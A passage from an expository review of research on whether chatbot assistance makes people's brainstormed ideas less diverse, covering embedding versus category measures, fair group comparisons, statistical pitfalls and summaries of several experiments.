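| Average pairwise similarity | 0.221 | 0.414–0.428 |
| Average similarity to the center | 0.466 | 0.639–0.650 |
| Average spanning tree link | 0.481 | 0.311–0.336 |

The tree result indicates that GPT-4's ideas were also closer to their neighbors. This result matters most here because the center measure would have followed the pairwise one anyway. The researchers divided the flattened map into 35 squares. The students' ideas occupied 20 of them and GPT-4's occupied 16.

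A similarity of 0.414 rather than 0.221 does not mean that GPT-4's ideas were nearly twice as alike, because cosine similarity has no natural unit and the typical score for two unrelated texts varies between embedding models. Statistical significance is not much help in judging the size of a difference either. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), which compared ways of prompting GPT-4 for varied products, found that a difference of about 0.01 was enough for significance between pools of 1,000 ideas. The gap in Study 2a is about twenty times that size, so it is hard to dismiss as trivial, but it could reflect differences in the ideas or in how they were written.

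### When wording passes for meaning

An embedding model processes the whole text, including parts unrelated to the idea, and this can distort the similarity score. Deng and colleagues give two examples. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day to strengthen the body, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit, such as apples and bananas. These suggestions are nearly the same, but their similarity was only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by a language model, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and a companion app.

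The fruit example is a clear error, but the kettlebell example is less clear. Sensors and a companion app are features of the product, so two products that share them are more alike. Even under the fitness taxonomy, both would probably count as smart equipment for tracking progress, and would differ only in whether they train strength or endurance. A high similarity score seems reasonable for two ideas that match on two of three dimensions.

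In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found both problems in mathematics, where it is easier to tell whether two solutions use the same approach. People judged 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions, and the researchers compared these judgements with embedding distances. Solutions to the same problem shared much standard material, such as the restated question, which made different approaches harder to detect. Light rewording had the opposite effect and could push two versions of one approach further apart than two different approaches.

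Embeddings were still good at distinguishing a set with one approach from a set with two, but much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. If the same holds for product ideas, text scores should be more reliable for detecting a severe loss of variety than for comparing two fairly diverse pools.

People's writing varies more in style than language models' writing. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 from language models on the same topics. An embedding model trained to detect writing style gave an average pairwise distance of 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the models' essays. One trained to detect meaning gave almost identical distances (0.825 and 0.824). The large difference in style barely affected the second comparison, so how much style contaminates a similarity score may depend a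 good deal on which embedding model researchers choose.

### Does wording exaggerate the gap?

Deng and colleagues compared the gap between people and GPT-4o on two embedding measures and three category measures. They drew random pools of 100 ideas from each source and divided the difference in average scores by the standard deviation of the pool scores. This puts measures with different units on a common scale.

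| Measure | Based on | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the center | Embeddings | 16.4 |
| Number of categories | Taxonomy | 6.8 |
| Average distance between categories | Taxonomy | 6.6 |
| Number of category combinations | Taxonomy | 5.0 |
| Percentage of unique concepts | Embeddings | 4.6 |

On the center measure, the gap is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as on the category measures. This is only weak evidence that wording exaggerates the difference, because the unique-concept measure also uses embeddings and gives the smallest gap. A standardized gap can also be large because a measure varies little from pool to pool, even if the underlying difference is modest. In Study 2a, the students and GPT-4 without examples were 4.2 standard deviations apart on average pairwise similarity but only 2.0 apart on similarity to the center, although those two measures contain almost the same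 information. Deng and colleagues say their comparison does not establish a single true gap or an inflation factor.

The conditions ranked in broadly the same order under both approaches, with GPT-4o given no special instructions always last. The most diverse set of model ideas came from sessions in which GPT-4o adopted a persona and revised its ideas to make them more different. This set contained more category combinations than the human ideas (264 against 208) but was less diverse on the center measure (10.1 against 11.6, where higher means more diverse). A claim that a model has matched human diversity can therefore depend on the measure used.

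### Rewriting all 400 ideas

A more direct test is to reword the ideas without changing their content, then measure similarity again. Terwiesch and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 product ideas in the style of a neutral product listing. They told Claude to avoid first-person pronouns, questions and exclamations, which were common in the students' pitches. Claude also had to keep each idea's content, add no features and stay within five words of the original length.

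| Comparison with students | Original gap | After rewriting | Also adjusted for word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 0.193 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.207 | 0.186 | 0.177 |

Rewriting removed 20% of the first gap and 10% of the second. Also adjusting for length increased the reductions to about 23% and 14%. Writing style therefore seems to explain between a tenth and a quarter of each gap in this data.

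This is better evidence about style than the comparison of standardized gaps, because the ideas, the embedding model and the measure all stayed the same. The test could still understate the effect of style if Claude left some of the students' phrasing in place, or overstate it if Claude removed unusual details that belonged to the ideas. The researchers calculated how similar each rewritten idea was to its original, but this check is limited because it relies on embeddings, which may have caused the problem. Having people read a sample of the pairs would help.

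The rewriting also kept stock features such as companion apps, which may account for some of the remaining gap. Whether that part of the gap is superficial depends on whether the reader sees these features as part of the product or as padding that a language model adds to every product. Rewriting the ideas again to keep only the need and the basic solution would show how much these features matter, but not whether they should count.

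The problem could be more serious in experiments where people use a chatbot. If many participants came up with their own ideas and used the chatbot only to tidy up the prose, their texts would become more alike even though their ideas did not, and an embedding measure could indicate narrowing that had not occurred. As a simple precaution, researchers can rewrite every answer in a common style before scoring it.

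### Why a study should report both

Text scores are useful for large pools of ideas and for tasks that lack a good taxonomy. They can detect differences within a category, such as between a folding drying rack and a retractable clothesline. Other researchers can also reproduce the scores exactly if they have the texts and the same embedding model. However, a change in average similarity from 0.22 to 0.41 does not show which ideas disappeared.

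Sorting ideas into categories can show how their content changed, for example that assisted students stopped proposing word-of-mouth campaigns and started proposing discounts. It also counts two differently worded versions of the same suggestion as one solution, provided that the coder recognizes the match. But the results depend on where someone draws the boundaries between categories.

The two approaches tend to fail in different ways, so a result that appears in both is more convincing than one that appears in either alone. They sometimes disagree, as text scores and hand counts did in a programming study covered later. If texts become more similar while the mix of solutions stays the same, the cause may be shared wording or shared features within each category. If people converge on one solution but describe it in their own words, the category measures may fall while the text scores barely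 change. The quickest way to explain a disagreement is usually to read the most similar pairs of ideas, along with some pairs from the same category that have low similarity.

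## What makes a comparison of assisted and unassisted groups fair?

Even with a good taxonomy or text score, researchers can reach the wrong answer if the two idea pools differ in something besides chatbot use. One group may have written more ideas or received different instructions, or raters may have guessed who used a chatbot. Researchers can prevent some of these problems through study design and correct others afterwards.

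### Larger pools cover more categories

Anderson and colleagues gave participants equal time with either tool. With ChatGPT, participants wrote more ideas, covered more categories and added more detail. The extra categories are weak evidence that ChatGPT broadened anyone's thinking, because a longer list usually covers more categories.

Ecologists face the same problem, since a longer walk through a forest turns up more species. They plot an accumulation curve, which here would show the number of categories found against the number of ideas read. The curve is steep at first, when almost every idea adds a category, and flattens as repeats become common. Because it flattens, the ratio of categories to ideas falls as a pool grows, so using that ratio to compare pools of different sizes penalizes the larger one.

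Suppose an assisted group writes 20 ideas in eight categories: nine chargers, four desk organizers, two lamps, and five products that each have their own category. An unassisted group writes ten ideas in seven categories. The assisted group seems slightly more diverse, but it wrote twice as many ideas. The ecologists Gotelli and Colwell recommend accumulation curves and rarefaction. Rarefaction estimates how many categories the larger set of ideas would have covered if it had been as small as the other set.

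Now draw ten of its 20 ideas at random. At least one charger is almost certain to be among them, and the chance for the desk organizers is 0.96. The chance that at least one lamp gets in is 1 − (10/20 × 9/19), or about 0.76. Each of the five single products has a chance of 0.5. The expected number of categories is therefore 1.00 + 0.96 + 0.76 + (5 × 0.50), or about 5.2, compared with seven for the unassisted group. The general formula is

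expected categories = Σᵢ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

where N is the size of the larger pool, Nᵢ is the number of its ideas in category i, n is the number of ideas drawn, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n ideas from N.

Average pairwise similarity does not systematically change with pool size; a larger pool mainly makes the average more precise. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) compared ideas from three language models with ideas from unaided people. Increasing the number of model outputs from 40 to 50 changed their similarity estimates by at most about 0.1%.

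It is usually better to sample people than ideas, because a random sample of ideas favors the people who produce the most. For a task in which 95 people wrote 659 slogans for a new smartphone, Azad and Baten therefore drew people first and then took one slogan from each. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies the same principle to chatbots by drawing complete runs instead of single items. Taking one idea per person measures only how much ideas differ between people. To include how much each person's own ideas differ, researchers can draw the same number of people from each group and the same number of ideas, at least two, from each person.

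Comparing equal numbers of ideas is not always right, because a company that wants to know what it gets from an hour of work should count any extra ideas as part of the benefit. In one analysis by Terwiesch and colleagues, the average distance between a student's idea and the closest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 when the pool of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000. Extra ideas from one source may also be worth less than extra ideas from another. Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, found that each additional college essay by a person contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. The difference grew as they included more essays, so a curve showing how new ideas accumulate with each essay is more informative than a comparison at a single size.

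### Estimating how many ideas remain unseen

Rarefaction shrinks the larger pool. A more ambitious approach estimates how many distinct ideas each group would produce if it never stopped. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, made this estimate with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If someone keeps catching fish and releasing them, frequent recaptures suggest a small population. Similarly, frequent repeats in an idea pool suggest that few distinct ideas remain to be found.

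Their model assumes that there are T distinct ideas and that each is equally likely to come up. The chance that the next idea is new then declines roughly exponentially, and the expected number of distinct ideas u among N ideas is

u = (1/a)(1 − e^(−aN)), where a = 1/T

Researchers count the ideas a group produces (N) and how many of them are distinct (u), then solve for the estimated total number of distinct ideas the group could produce (T). Kornish and Ulrich applied this method to five sets of ideas from innovation courses. In two of the sets, students happened to produce the same number of distinct ideas.

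| | Products for college students under $50 | Classroom technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 311 |
| Distinct ideas | 271 | 271 |
| Estimated total of distinct ideas | 2,115 | 1,103 |
| 95% interval | 1,333–3,333 | 806–1,493 |

The estimate for classroom technologies is about half as large because that set contained 40 repeats instead of 19. Small changes in the number of repeats change the estimate a lot, which is also why the intervals are so wide.

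The estimates also depend heavily on when two ideas count as the same. Those in the table treat a pair as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both ideas said so. With a threshold of 50%, the 290 student products contain 252 distinct ideas, and the formula gives a total of only about 1,000. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the products by the specific need they served, such as carrying small items while traveling, and by general category. The class had found about an eighth of the possible products at the 70% threshold, but it had covered 147 of an estimated 225 needs and 88 of an estimated 103 categories.

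The assumption that all ideas are equally likely is a bigger concern when people use a chatbot. When Kornish and Ulrich allowed some ideas to be more popular than others, their estimate for the student products rose modestly, from 2,115 to 2,334. If a chatbot keeps suggesting the same few products, the formula will give a low total even if many rare ideas remain, and so could exaggerate how much the range of ideas has narrowed.

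Other estimators do not assume equal popularity. The Good–Turing method, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies to chatbot answers, uses the number of categories that appear exactly once. The assisted group in the rarefaction example had five such categories among 20 ideas, so the chance that its next idea would belong to a new category is about 5/20, or 25%. The Chao1 estimator gives a total, but *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies it to music, notes that this is only a minimum. If the minimum is 50 for one group and 80 for another, the first group could still have more ideas left to find. Rarefaction is safer for comparing two groups because it uses only the ideas that people actually wrote.

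### Which ideas belong in the comparison?

To measure how diverse a group's ideas are, researchers should compare each idea only with others from the same group. Including ideas from other groups can hide narrowing.

Suppose ten assisted and ten unassisted people propose one idea each. The average distance is 0.2 between two assisted ideas, 0.6 between two unassisted ideas, and 1.0 between an assisted idea and an unassisted one. Within the groups, the gap in diversity is 0.4. If researchers instead compare each idea with all 19 others, nine come from the same group and ten from the other:

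- assisted: (9 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.0) / 19 = 0.62
- unassisted: (9 × 0.6 + 10 × 1.0) / 19 = 0.81

The gap shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.19 because more than half of each score comes from the distance between the groups, which is the same for both. With unequal groups, the result can reverse. If five people had a chatbot and 15 did not, the assisted ideas would score 0.83 and the unassisted ones 0.71, although the assisted ideas are still much more alike.

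The diversity of a mixed pool is a separate question. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, calculate how diverse a population's ideas are when a share x of people use an AI tool:

diversity = (1 − x)² × D(unassisted) + x² × D(assisted) + 2x(1 − x) × D(across)

Each D is an average distance, within one group or across the two. With the distances from the example, diversity is 0.6 if no one uses a chatbot, 0.7 if half the people do, and 0.2 if everyone does. The mixed population is the most diverse because it contains two quite different kinds of ideas. A study that measures only the mixed pool could therefore find an increase in diversity even though assistance makes people's ideas more alike.

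*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing each idea with the center of all other ideas in the same experimental condition. To track changes, it also compares each participant's refined idea with the center of the initial ideas. This second comparison shows how far ideas moved from the original center, but not necessarily how diverse they became. If every participant replaced a different first idea with the same unusual product, the refined ideas would be identical, yet all could be far from the original center.

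Azad and Baten also keep model ideas and human ideas in separate pools. They divide the average distance between model ideas by the average distance between human ideas for the same task, so a ratio of 1 means equal diversity. This adjusts for the task, since people also repeat one another more when a task allows few different ideas.

Scoring novelty by rarity raises a similar problem, because an idea's rarity depends on whether it is counted within its own group or across both groups. Suppose seven of ten assisted students propose a shelf with a charger, four of ten unassisted students propose a drying rack, and neither idea appears in the other group. These most popular ideas have shares of 70% and 40% within their groups, but 35% and 20% among all 20 students. Pooling the groups therefore makes both ideas look rarer and halves the difference between them.

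An outside reference can hide the repetition completely. If researchers score rarity against last year's class, and nobody in that class proposed a charging shelf, all seven shelves will get the highest possible score.

### What raters see and reward

Raters who know that an idea came from a chatbot user may judge it differently. In their novelty survey, Terwiesch and colleagues hid the source of each idea. They also randomized the order, which helps because a rater may find the fifth desk organizer in a row duller than the first. About 20 people rated each idea, and each rater saw about 40 ideas.

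Raters who don't know whether a chatbot helped with an idea can still see how polished the writing is. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make writing more varied on the surface while making the underlying ideas more alike. If so, raters might judge a pool of ideas to be more creative even though its range has narrowed.

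In Study 1b, Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether polished writing raises quality ratings. GPT-4 rewrote all 200 student ideas in the style of its own product descriptions, without adding details. A new panel rated how likely they were to buy each product, and no rater saw both versions of the same idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.3), which was not statistically significant. Writing style therefore seems to explain little of GPT-4's advantage in the original comparison, where its ideas outscored the students' by about six to nine points.

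The result may not apply to people who write less well. The researchers note that these were MBA students trained in pitching, so their descriptions may have left less room for improvement. The ratings of an idea's two versions were also only moderately correlated (0.53), so wording could still help some ideas and hurt others, although much of the disagreement may come from using different raters.

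Differences in length are harder to handle. The rewritten ideas averaged 82 words and the originals 63, but adjusting for word count did not change the conclusion of Study 1b. In a free-chat study, though, the extra words may contain extra ideas, so adjusting for length could remove part of the chatbot's real effect. It makes sense to report results with and without the adjustment.

A rubric can also reward plans that follow a common template. Suppose a marketing rubric gives one point each for naming a customer segment, a sales channel and a measurable goal. If chatbots routinely include all three, assisted students will get higher marks for similar-looking plans, while an unusual proposal that would work well may lose points. The student trial discussed later raises this issue. The risk is lower when the raters are potential customers or experts who have not seen a model answer, though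 they may still favor familiar ideas.

In Study 1c, the average novelty rating was 40.6% for the students' ideas, 36.7% for ideas GPT-4 wrote without examples of successful products, and 36.1% for ideas it wrote with examples. Both GPT-4 averages were lower than the students' by a small but statistically significant amount. All three averages fell between "slightly novel" (25%) and "moderately novel" (50%).

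The same GPT-4 ideas were much more similar to one another than the students' ideas were. These findings do not conflict, because raters compared each product with others they already knew. Each rater also saw only about a tenth of the 400 ideas, so they would have missed many of the near-duplicates.

### Matching instructions and keeping chatbots out of the unassisted group

Both groups should get the same task description, time limit, payment and encouragement to be original. If only the assisted group watches a tutorial with sample ideas, the tutorial may make its answers more alike. Showing both groups the same tutorial would remove this difference in how they are treated.

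Deng and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons that gave special instructions to a model but not to people. If a request to revise ideas for variety helps a model, it might also help people, and researchers cannot find out by testing only the model. In their own basic comparison, Deng and colleagues gave people and model sessions closely matched requests for one fitness product at a time. People could see the ideas they had already submitted, so each new request to the model included its previous answers.

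A mismatch between groups is less of a problem if it works against the finding. Terwiesch and colleagues told only GPT-4 not to repeat earlier ideas. That instruction should have widened the model's pool of ideas, so it is unlikely to explain why the pool was narrower.

Unassisted participants may use a chatbot without permission, especially in online studies. Deng and colleagues measured how long each person spent away from the survey screen and excluded anyone who was away for more than 10% of the session, which reduced their sample from 121 people to 99. This rule may remove honest participants who checked their email, and it cannot detect chatbot use on a phone. Terwiesch and colleagues avoided the problem by using student ideas from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, but students' needs and the products available to them may have changed since then.

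Secret chatbot use in the unassisted group can hide narrowing by making the two groups more alike, but it can also exaggerate it. To see both effects in the formula from Nguyen and colleagues, suppose that 20% of the supposedly unassisted group secretly uses a chatbot, and keep the earlier distances of 0.6 between unassisted ideas and 0.2 between assisted ones. If the distance between an assisted and an unassisted idea is also 0.6, the group's measured diversity falls slightly, to 0.58. If that distance is 1.0, measured diversity rises to 0.71, because the assisted ideas differ more from the unassisted ideas than the unassisted ideas differ from each other.

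Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but excluding people afterward can create a new imbalance. An exclusion rule that applies only to the unassisted group may remove its least motivated members while similarly unmotivated people remain in the assisted group. Dropping assisted participants who ignored the chatbot has a similar effect. Researchers can apply the same attention checks to both groups and also report results that include everyone in their originally assigned group.

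### How many independent observations are there?

Diversity is a property of a group, so two groups provide only two diversity scores, however many people they contain. Researchers often get around this by giving each person or idea a score, such as its average similarity to the rest of its pool, and running an ordinary statistical test on those scores. But these scores violate the test's assumption of independence. The similarity between Ana's idea and Ben's is part of both their scores, so if Ben changes his idea, every score in the group changes.

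Terwiesch and colleagues tested per-idea scores in this way. Their 200 student ideas came from a class of 50 people. Each of GPT-4's two pools was closer to one long session than to 100 separate ones, because the model received summaries of its earlier ideas. The difference between the pools is large enough that it is probably real, but the very small p-values overstate the evidence about new students and new sessions.

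One solution is to use nominal groups, which researchers form from people who worked separately. They calculate one diversity score per group and compare the scores. The groups should not share members, so 99 people can form at most nine independent groups of ten.

Deng and colleagues instead drew groups of ten from the same 99 people 100 times. The human groups covered 26.3 categories on average and the model groups 18.8. Each draw reasonably represents what a group of ten might produce, but the average person appeared in about ten of the 100 draws, so the draws are not new evidence. The researchers ran t-tests (a standard comparison of two averages) that treated them as new evidence. The standard error in such a test shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so making 10,000 draws instead of 100 would cut it to a tenth without adding any participants.

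Increasing the number of random draws can turn a non-significant difference into a significant one. When only the first idea from each of ten participants was counted, human groups covered an average of 14.29 categories, and groups of model sessions that had each adopted the persona of an ordinary person covered 14.05. With 100 draws, the p-value was 0.30. With 10,000 draws and the same averages, it would be far below 0.001. The p-values for small differences are therefore not informative, but the main difference between people and the default model would probably still be significant in a better test, because it is much larger than the variation from one draw to the next.

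A permutation test avoids this problem. Researchers calculate the difference in diversity between the real groups. They then shuffle the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" among the participants, keeping each person's ideas together, and recalculate the difference. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. More shuffles make this share more precise but do not systematically lower it. With three people in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided p-value cannot be below 5%.

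The shuffling has to match how the researchers assigned people. If they assigned whole classes, as in the Bocconi experiment, they should shuffle whole classes. Students in one class share a teacher and talk to one another, so their ideas may be alike for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. With 200 students in four classes, two of them assisted, there are only six possible arrangements, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 17%. Researchers would need more classes to lower that minimum, however many students they added to the existing four. If each participant uses both tools, as in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, researchers should swap the two tool labels within each participant.

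### A checklist for reading a study

- Compare the same number of people, and the same number of ideas from each, or look for an accumulation curve.
- Check that the diversity score for each group uses only pairs of ideas from that group.
- Find out what "novel" was relative to: other participants, an earlier class, or products on the market.
- Check whether raters were blind to the source, and whether polish, length or the rubric could have favored one group.
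- Compare the instructions, time and training that each group received.
- Look for unauthorized chatbot use, and for exclusions that affected only one group.
- Count the people, classes or sessions that researchers assigned independently, and ignore p-values that treat ideas, pairs or repeated draws as independent.

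## Do people who use a chatbot produce more similar ideas?

People who use a chatbot usually produce more similar ideas, but the average effect across experiments is small. A few experiments found no narrowing or even an increase in diversity. The result seems to depend on the task, on whether the person or the chatbot supplies the idea, and on what the comparison group did.

### Better toys, but the same toy

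In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity* (2024), Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung ran six randomized experiments in which people worked with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with a web search or with no help. The tasks included thinking of a gift, finding new uses for household items and designing a toy from everyday objects. Each person submitted one idea, and outside raters scored how original and how practical it was. ChatGPT users' ideas scored 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations higher. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (2025), Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same main results.

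In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch used the same data to examine how similar the ideas were. In the experiment with the most striking results, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the toys invented by ChatGPT users, 6% were unique, compared with 100% of those from people who worked unaided. Nine ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the Wharton research center where Meincke worked.

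The nine identical names are harder to dispute than the percentages, which depend on a similarity threshold. ChatGPT probably suggested the same toy and name to several people, who submitted both.

Across five experiments, the researchers made 45 statistical comparisons and found significantly lower diversity of ideas with ChatGPT in 37 of them. Those 37 results are weaker evidence than 37 independent results would be, because 45 comparisons from five experiments must reuse many of the same ideas. One experiment showed no clear drop, and the researchers suggest that its task was too constrained for people's ideas to vary much even without ChatGPT.

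Both papers can be right, because Lee and Chung scored ideas one at a time and the reanalysis scored the pool of ideas as a whole. The disagreement is about whether better individual ideas mean better brainstorming. It is less clear how far either result applies to ordinary chatbot use. Lee and Chung told the assisted participants to use ChatGPT, and people who have to submit only one idea have little reason to look past the first good suggestion. Knowledge at Wharton also reports that participants often typed similar prompts, which would make similar suggestions more likely.

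### An early result from short stories

Much of the concern that chatbots narrow the range of ideas goes back to an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which 293 participants wrote short stories. A story doesn't have to solve a problem, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about innovation tasks.

About 88% of the writers who could request a story idea from GPT-4 did so. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a similarity scale from 0 to 100. Stories by writers who could get one AI idea scored 0.87 points higher than unassisted stories, and stories by those who could get up to five scored 0.72 points higher. Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of the unassisted stories' scores. The percentages sound larger than the point differences but describe the same result, and they depend on the two most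 extreme unassisted stories, which set the range.

The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unassisted stories, which suggests that writers stayed near the ideas they were given. Offering more ideas did little to prevent the narrowing, perhaps because writers who could request five asked for an average of only 2.55.

Doshi, Hauser and their coauthors have since found the same pattern in other settings, including humorous captions and collaborative storytelling. Individual work was better, but the work as a whole was less varied (*The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

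### Who comes up with the idea?

A chatbot can write an idea for someone, suggest changes to it, or ask questions that help the person think. *Partnering with Generative AI* compared these roles in a randomized experiment with 486 adults in the UK. The task was to find a new use for existing car features, such as cameras, speakers or sensors. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but they behaved differently:

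- In the model-led group, the participant typed an idea of up to ten words, and the chatbot rewrote and expanded it.
- In the suggestion group, the chatbot responded to the participant's first idea with three alternatives, then offered three ways to develop the idea further.
- In the question group, the chatbot offered a fact or an analogy and asked the participant for a new version of the idea. After coming up with three alternatives, the participant chose one and answered questions about it.
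- In the free-chat group, participants used an ordinary chatbot however they liked and could copy its answers.
- The unassisted group had no chatbot.

Four people who worked on innovation at a car manufacturer rated the ideas' quality. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between each idea's embedding and the center of the other ideas in the same group.

| Group | Quality | Diversity |
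|---|---|---|
| Question | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| Unassisted | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| Suggestion | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 |

The model-led group had the best ideas and the least diversity, which fits the familiar pattern. Free chat is closer to how people normally use a chatbot, and its ideas were no better than unassisted ones but seemed more diverse. The planned statistical tests compared the diversity of the chatbot groups with one another, not with the unassisted group. By a rough calculation from the published averages, diversity was about 2.3 standard errors higher with free chat than in the unassisted group, and about 2.8 lower in the model-led group. Both differences are less certain than these figures suggest, because each idea's score depends on the other ideas in its group.

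The free-chat result may not mean that the chatbot gave people more varied ideas. The researchers suggest that pasting in the instructions is not enough for a task this complex, so some participants may have got little useful help. Others may have copied long answers from GPT-4.1. Mixing chatbot prose with people's own short descriptions could raise the pool's average distance because the writing styles differ, even if the ideas do not.

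Writing style may also explain some of the narrowing in the model-led group. These participants thought of an idea before the chatbot responded, so they did not all start from the same suggestion. But GPT-4.1 then rewrote every idea, and in 18 of the 20 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant accepted the new version without adding anything. The chatbot may have added similar features to different ideas, or just described them in similar language. Rewriting the ideas from all five groups in one style before scoring them would help separate these explanations.

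The question group's results are the most encouraging, because its ideas were both better and more diverse than the unassisted group's. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the chatbot mentioned that some cameras work in low light and infrared, the participant developed this into a personal security system that detects threats. However, the chatbot made everyone in this group think of three alternatives, while the unassisted participants needed only one idea, so some of the benefit could come from being asked to keep thinking. In a fairer comparison, unassisted participants would also write three alternatives.

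The suggestion group also had to consider alternatives, but the chatbot wrote them, and the group's ideas were slightly less diverse than those produced without assistance. This makes it more plausible that people need to produce the alternatives themselves.

### Programming problems

*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) studied 20 student programmers. Each solved two problems with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running GPT-4.1, and two others without it. Each pair included an algorithmic problem, with a limit on the time or memory the program could use, and a problem that involved designing an application or feature, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts.

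The researchers removed incorrect solutions, converted the rest to embeddings and measured the distance between solutions to the same problem. For algorithmic problems, the average distance was 44.9% lower with Copilot. For design problems it was 15.0% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant, and its direction varied across the four design problems.

The 44.9% figure comes from very few programs. The researchers assigned problems at random, and the number of people who solved each one varied. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and include solutions that the researchers later excluded as incorrect.

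| Algorithmic problem | Solutions without Copilot | Solutions with Copilot | Average distance without | Average distance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0.361 | 0.231 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| Third | 7 | 1 | | |
| Fourth | 1 | 11 | | |

Only the first two problems allow a direct comparison, because similarity can't be measured from a single solution. The 0.231 is the distance between only two programs. The decline was significant in every version of the analysis the researchers tried, so it is unlikely to depend on one statistical choice, but it could still depend on these two problems.

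Two researchers also identified the main strategy in each solution by hand and counted the unique ones. The paper's text reports 18 in each condition, but its table gives 20 without Copilot and 19 with it. The table lists nine unique strategies without Copilot and six with it for algorithmic problems, and 11 without it and 13 with it for design problems. None of these differences was significant.

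Saghi and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that a count of strategies doesn't measure how evenly people are spread across them, so Copilot users could have clustered around a few popular strategies without lowering the count much. This is a good explanation, and listing how many participants chose each strategy would test it.

The embeddings may also have partly measured the form of the solutions. With Copilot, 35 of the 40 solutions were working programs. Without it, only 19 were, and the rest included unfinished code and descriptions in plain English. The researchers chose an embedding model that was supposed to handle such differences, but finished programs in Copilot's style may still look more uniform than a mixture of code and notes.

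Participants spent significantly less time generating ideas when they had Copilot, and four of them gave it the entire problem statement. The effect might have been larger with Copilot's normal settings. The researchers turned off automatic code completion because, in pilot sessions, it often supplied most of a solution before people started to think.

### A chatbot or another person?

Most of these experiments compare people who have a chatbot with people who work alone, but in many workplaces the alternative to a chatbot is talking to a colleague. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* reports a preregistered experiment in which people took turns with either another person (68 pairs) or GPT-4o (72 pairs) to think of unusual uses for objects and write short stories.

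Working with GPT-4o did not produce more original or more diverse ideas than working with a person. GPT-4o's contributions initially seemed more creative mainly because they were longer. People's contributions were less creative when their partner was GPT-4o, while human pairs worked together more effectively over time.

GPT-4o failed to increase diversity, which is a weaker finding than a reduction would be. The finding still suggests that a chatbot is a poor replacement for a colleague when the aim is more varied ideas. A plausible reason is that each human pair combined two people with different knowledge, whereas all 72 people in the other group used the same chatbot.

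In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, different people's ideas were less distinct with ChatGPT than with the Oblique Strategies cards. The cards are meant to push people in odd directions, so part of the difference may come from the cards making ideas more varied rather than from ChatGPT making them more similar.

### When AI examples increased diversity

The clearest contrary result comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries read a set of example ideas, then suggested creative uses for objects such as a tire, a shoe and a table. Some sets contained only ideas from earlier participants, while others also included a few or many from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

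When the examples included many AI ideas, participants' own ideas were more diverse, measured by the median distance between pairs of embeddings, and diversity grew faster as the experiment went on. A few AI ideas had no such effect. The researchers conclude that AI made ideas "different, not better", because individual ideas were no more creative in either case.

This contradicts the toy experiment less directly than it might seem. A person who chats with ChatGPT can describe the task and submit the finished answer, whereas a person who reads a few examples still has to come up with something. The volunteers could borrow from what they had read, but they could not ask ChatGPT for more or different examples, or have it develop an idea for them.

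The comparison group also differs, because participants who saw no AI ideas still read the latest ideas from earlier participants in the same condition. If one person proposed a tire swing, the next few would read about it and might propose something related, which later participants would then read. AI ideas came from outside this chain and may have kept participants from returning to the same few uses. The experiment therefore tests the effect of replacing some human examples with AI ones, not what happens when people who would have worked alone start using a chatbot.

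Reading AI ideas can also reduce diversity. Like the volunteers, Doshi and Hauser's writers did not converse with GPT-4, but their stories became more alike. GPT-4 gave them a starting point for their own story, whereas the volunteers read several examples and then had to think of another use. In addition, the unassisted writers in Doshi and Hauser's comparison read no examples.

### Why two reviews give different averages

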